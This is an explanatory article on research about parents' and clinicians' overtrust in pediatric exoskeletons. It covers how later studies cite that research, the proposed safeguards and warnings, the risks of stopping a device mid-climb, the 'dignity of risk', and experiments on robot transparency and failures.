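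*Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues that grew out of a 2020 workshop, cites the parent survey only for its definition of overtrust. It also credits Wagner, Borenstein and Howard with using pediatric exoskeletons to show how children may overtrust a device and how parents may be too emotionally invested to judge the risks. But it cites their 2018 magazine column for this, which is about evacuations and self-driving cars and does not discuss exoskeletons. The points about children and emotional investment resemble the background section of the survey article, which gives them as reasons for concern before reporting any results.

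Helmi and colleagues go furthest, summarizing the survey as "finding that most parents tend to overtrust the functionality and reliability of exoskeletons", although the survey's questions covered neither. They add that, "perhaps alarmingly", the follow-up study found that parents trusted the technology more than clinicians did, but that study compared parents' trust in their own child with clinicians' trust in children in general.

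## What did the authors recommend, and does later work support it?

Borenstein and colleagues made modest recommendations in the survey article. They wanted families to have a realistic idea of what an exoskeleton can and cannot do, and they suggested reminding parents not to leave a child unattended in one. Parents disagreed about whether the device should warn them or the child first, so the researchers proposed a setting to let each family choose. They also encouraged roboticists to practice participatory design, in which parents and other caregivers help design a device, so that engineers do not have to guess what families want.

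The authors recommended that researchers use larger and more diverse samples, interviews, and longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Such studies could show whether trust changes with use, whether some devices encourage overtrust more than others, and which kinds of training reduce the risk.

Most of this would be sensible even if parents did not overtrust exoskeletons. A parent who already knows that the device cannot prevent a fall loses little by hearing it again. But in other publications the authors proposed measures that would restrict what a child can do, which are harder to justify without better evidence that parents' trust is misplaced.

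### Proposals in their other publications

In their 2017 chapter, Borenstein and colleagues suggested several ways to keep users alert. An exoskeleton could be set to work only if the user pressed a button at intervals, or only while the child's main caregiver was nearby or had given permission. Under what they called adjustable autonomy, parents could choose to receive fewer notices once the robot seemed reliable. A robot could also be designed to fail from time to time, an idea based on a 1993 study in which an automated system's occasional mistakes kept people vigilant. The most extreme option was to design the robot not to perform certain tasks.

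Some of these ideas conflict with the authors' account of overtrust. They warn that people who can get through a treatment routine without much thought may not notice the risk, but pressing a button every few minutes could soon become that kind of routine. They also argue that people discount the possibility of failure when a machine has been reliable, which is when adjustable autonomy would let a parent turn off the notices. Requiring a caregiver nearby seems more promising, although a father within range of the sensor may be cooking dinner and not watching the stairs.

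The authors' September 2018 column, which is mostly about evacuation robots and self-driving cars, adds three recommendations. Designers should avoid features that encourage people to think of a robot as human. Robots should be able to tell whether a user is paying attention, is a child, or has an impairment that increases the risk. People should have the chance to learn how a robot may fail, and the robot should warn them about situations it may not be able to handle.

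The first recommendation matters less for an exoskeleton, which usually has no face or voice, than for a robot that coaches a child through exercises. Tracking attention is easier in a car, where the driver sits in front of the controls, than in a house, where the parent may be in another room. A warning about stairs ahead would be more useful to a family if it came early enough.

### The stopping problem

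The clinicians' most common response was that an exoskeleton should stop working in a risky situation, even though stopping mid-climb could cause a fall. More than a third of them chose this response, as did a smaller share of parents.

In the 2017 chapter, Borenstein and colleagues show why the timing of a deliberate failure matters, using the example of a child who wants to climb a ladder in an exoskeleton. A failure before the climb may frustrate the child but can't cause a fall from a great height, whereas a failure on the ladder would almost certainly cause an injury.

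The same applies to stairs, where the device could stop safely only if it recognized the staircase while the child was still on the floor. If it didn't detect the danger until the child was on the fourth step, it should probably keep supporting the child and call for help. Even on a flat floor, a sudden stop could catch a child mid-stride.

"Stop working" could also mean different things. The child's knees might buckle if the motors lost power, or the child might be left balancing on one leg if the joints locked. Neither survey specified the kind of failure. The clinicians had just answered a question that gave "trying to climb stairs without supervision" as an example of a risky situation, so some may have pictured a device that stops at the foot of the stairs, which would be much safer than one that stops halfway up.

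Only 5% of the clinicians wanted the device to slow down, and most of the rest preferred a warning. About 29% chose a sound and 9% a vibration. None chose a visual warning, the most popular option among parents. Nine clinicians wrote in that the warning should suit the child's abilities and situation. That seems right, since a beep is no use to a deaf child and a complicated message may confuse a child with a cognitive delay.

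The clinicians also thought differently about who should get the first warning. About 72% chose the parent and 17% chose the child. A parent standing next to the child could act on the warning, but one who got it by text message in the kitchen could not reach the stairs in time. Warning both at once, which only 4% of clinicians suggested, would avoid the choice.

### Safety and the freedom to take risks

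A robot that will not climb stairs protects the child from a fall, but it also takes a decision away from the child or the parents. Borenstein and colleagues describe this as a conflict between self-determination and beneficence, the duty to act for a patient's good. They say the right balance depends on the child's age, experience, and physical and mental well-being, and they do not propose a general rule. They briefly consider programming robots to follow an ethical theory such as Kant's or utilitarianism, but doubt it would be wise to hold robots to a theory that people do not follow strictly.

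The child stands to lose what disability scholars call the "dignity of risk". The phrase goes back to Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, who argued in 1972 that well-meant overprotection denied them a normal part of life and could itself be degrading. Other children run, climb and fall over, and their parents mostly accept this. Demanding that a disabled child never take such risks would hold that child to a stricter standard. One respondent in the clinician study similarly wrote that "children want to be children" and would try anything the device allowed, especially to keep up with their peers.

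This argument does not justify every risk. The clinician study lists bone fractures among the dangers of exoskeletons, and a child who falls in a rigid frame may be hurt more badly than one who falls without it. A father who thinks the device will catch his daughter hasn't accepted the risk of a fall, because he doesn't know about it. Telling him about the risk makes her safer and leaves the family free to decide, whereas a device designed not to climb takes the decision away even from a family that understands the danger.

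Supervision is a possible compromise, but the authors' advice to remind parents not to leave a child unattended seems to conflict with their earlier view that constant monitoring at home is impractical. Some clinicians also had doubts about whether parents would monitor a child in an exoskeleton. Half somewhat or completely trusted parents to do so, 31% trusted them with some concern, and 19% were concerned that they might not. A narrower rule, such as staying within arm's reach on stairs and uneven ground, would be easier to follow and would cover the most obvious dangers.

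### Do explanations help?

The authors hoped that people would trust robots more appropriately if they understood how the robots work and fail. An experiment with a home healthcare robot gives this idea only weak support. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people online a video of a robot telling a fictional user to take medication at 4 p.m., although the user remembered 5 p.m. Participants imagined themselves as the user and decided what to do.

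In one version, the robot only stated the time. In the more transparent version, it answered the user's doubts with a detailed explanation and records from its system. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. The sociable version greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured as it spoke.

Of the 166 participants who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of either transparency or sociability on these decisions, or on how much participants said they trusted the robot. But the counts they published differ in the direction Borenstein and his coauthors would expect. 63% of participants followed the transparent robot and 73% followed the less transparent one, while 74% followed the sociable robot and 62% followed the less sociable one.

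With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. A rough calculation suggests that the true effect of transparency is between a 25-percentage-point reduction in following the robot and a 3-point increase. Explanations did not stop most people from following the robot, but the experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless.

Transparency did change how participants explained the disagreement. With the less transparent robot, half thought the user had probably made a mistake, such as misremembering the time, and only 5% thought someone else had changed the robot's information. With the transparent robot, 22% blamed the user and 35% suspected someone else. This is not very surprising, because the robot's explanation mentioned an iPad and a shared family account. Participants who blamed the user were much more likely to follow the robot (87%) than those who suspected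 another person (34%).

Wang and colleagues interpret the results as a tendency toward overtrust, but a stored schedule may well be more accurate than someone's memory, and the video did not show which was right. Better evidence of overtrust is that 16 of the 35 participants who thought the robot was the most likely source of the error would still have taken the medication when it told them to. But they were deciding for an imaginary patient and risked nothing themselves.

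### Do failures help?

The evacuation experiments already gave reason to doubt that having robots fail deliberately would make people more cautious, since people followed a robot that had performed poorly minutes earlier. In a virtual reality study led by UC Merced, nearly three in five participants followed a robot into danger even after it had lost its way and admitted its mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*.

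The admissions may even have been part of the problem. In the 2015 simulations, an apology or a promise restored people's willingness to follow a robot that had made a mistake. A robot that admits an error may therefore seem honest and become more trusted, even though the admission was meant to make people careful. Telling people what the robot is likely to get wrong next would be more useful.

However, a brain study by Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, found that people grew more suspicious of a humanoid robot when it made errors, especially if it was expressive in conversation. This complicates the advice against humanlike features, because an expressive robot might win more trust while it works well and lose more when it fails. Still, feeling suspicious of a robot in conversation is different from refusing to follow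 it during a fire.

Unlike a warning, a deliberate failure might also make a child fall. The evidence that a deliberate failure would make parents more careful is too weak to justify that risk, except perhaps in a clinic where a therapist is holding on to the child.

### Could the robot detect overtrust?

*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) takes up the idea of machines that monitor their users. It argues that people tend to overtrust AI by default, and that in many contexts AI systems will need to estimate this tendency and counter it where necessary. It draws on its authors' experiments on grave decisions and suggests ways to prepare artificial agents to do this. These are proposals, and the paper does not show that such agents would make a child in an exoskeleton safer.

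It would be especially hard for an exoskeleton to estimate a parent's trust. Its sensors could detect that a child is approaching the stairs and perhaps that no adult is nearby. They could not detect whether the mother in the next room thinks the device prevents falls or has watched her son climb those stairs safely many times. If the device classified both cases as overtrust, a mother in the second case might get so annoyed that she stopped using it.

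### Training families

In the clinician study, the authors recommended educating parents before a child first wears an exoskeleton, and suggested that the FDA, manufacturers or others might require it. The training would cover the device's limits, risks and possible failures. Children, parents and clinicians could even experience or watch failures under controlled conditions. The authors also wanted clinicians to earn certificates for pediatric exoskeletons, as some manufacturers already required before clinicians could prescribe their adult devices.

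The FDA already required some training. Its 2015 regulation on powered leg exoskeletons requires manufacturers to provide a training program for the clinician, the user and a companion, who for a child would usually be a parent. After the training, all three must be able to identify safe environments, use every safety feature, and operate the device in conditions like those it is meant for. Manufacturers must also warn against activities and places that increase the user's risk. The authors' proposal goes further mainly by letting families see the device fail.

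That addition may be the most valuable part. In the drone experiment, participants often deferred to a robot even though the researchers had warned them about its limits, so a warning in a manual is unlikely to be enough. People in the evacuation experiments followed a robot even after seeing it fail, but they had to decide quickly, and nobody had explained what the earlier mistakes meant. A therapist could show parents what happens when a child in an exoskeleton misses a step, with a harness to prevent a fall, and then discuss what to do at home. Researchers could test this quite easily by asking parents before and after the session what they expect the device to do.

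### Involving parents

Later projects have followed some of the authors' advice about research. The Italian team asked parents what they needed from a hand exoskeleton before designing one, and the MOTION project asked parents what training they wanted. Both are steps toward participatory design, although parents have much less influence when they answer a questionnaire than when they help build and test a device. Neither project tracked how parents' trust changed over time, and the authors' next study was another one-time survey, this time of clinicians.

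In a later book, *Rebooting the Machines* (2026), Howard argues that AI has no moral center of its own and that the public, not only developers, must help decide which values guide it. One chapter covers nonhuman doctors and another covers the benefits and failures of AI for disabled people. Both are close to the subject of the parent survey, but neither the chapter titles nor the publisher's description mentions overtrust or exoskeletons. In his endorsement, the roboticist Rodney Brooks says the book shows that AI systems will be widely accepted only if they can be trusted. His concern is whether AI deserves trust, whereas the survey was about parents who might trust robots too much.
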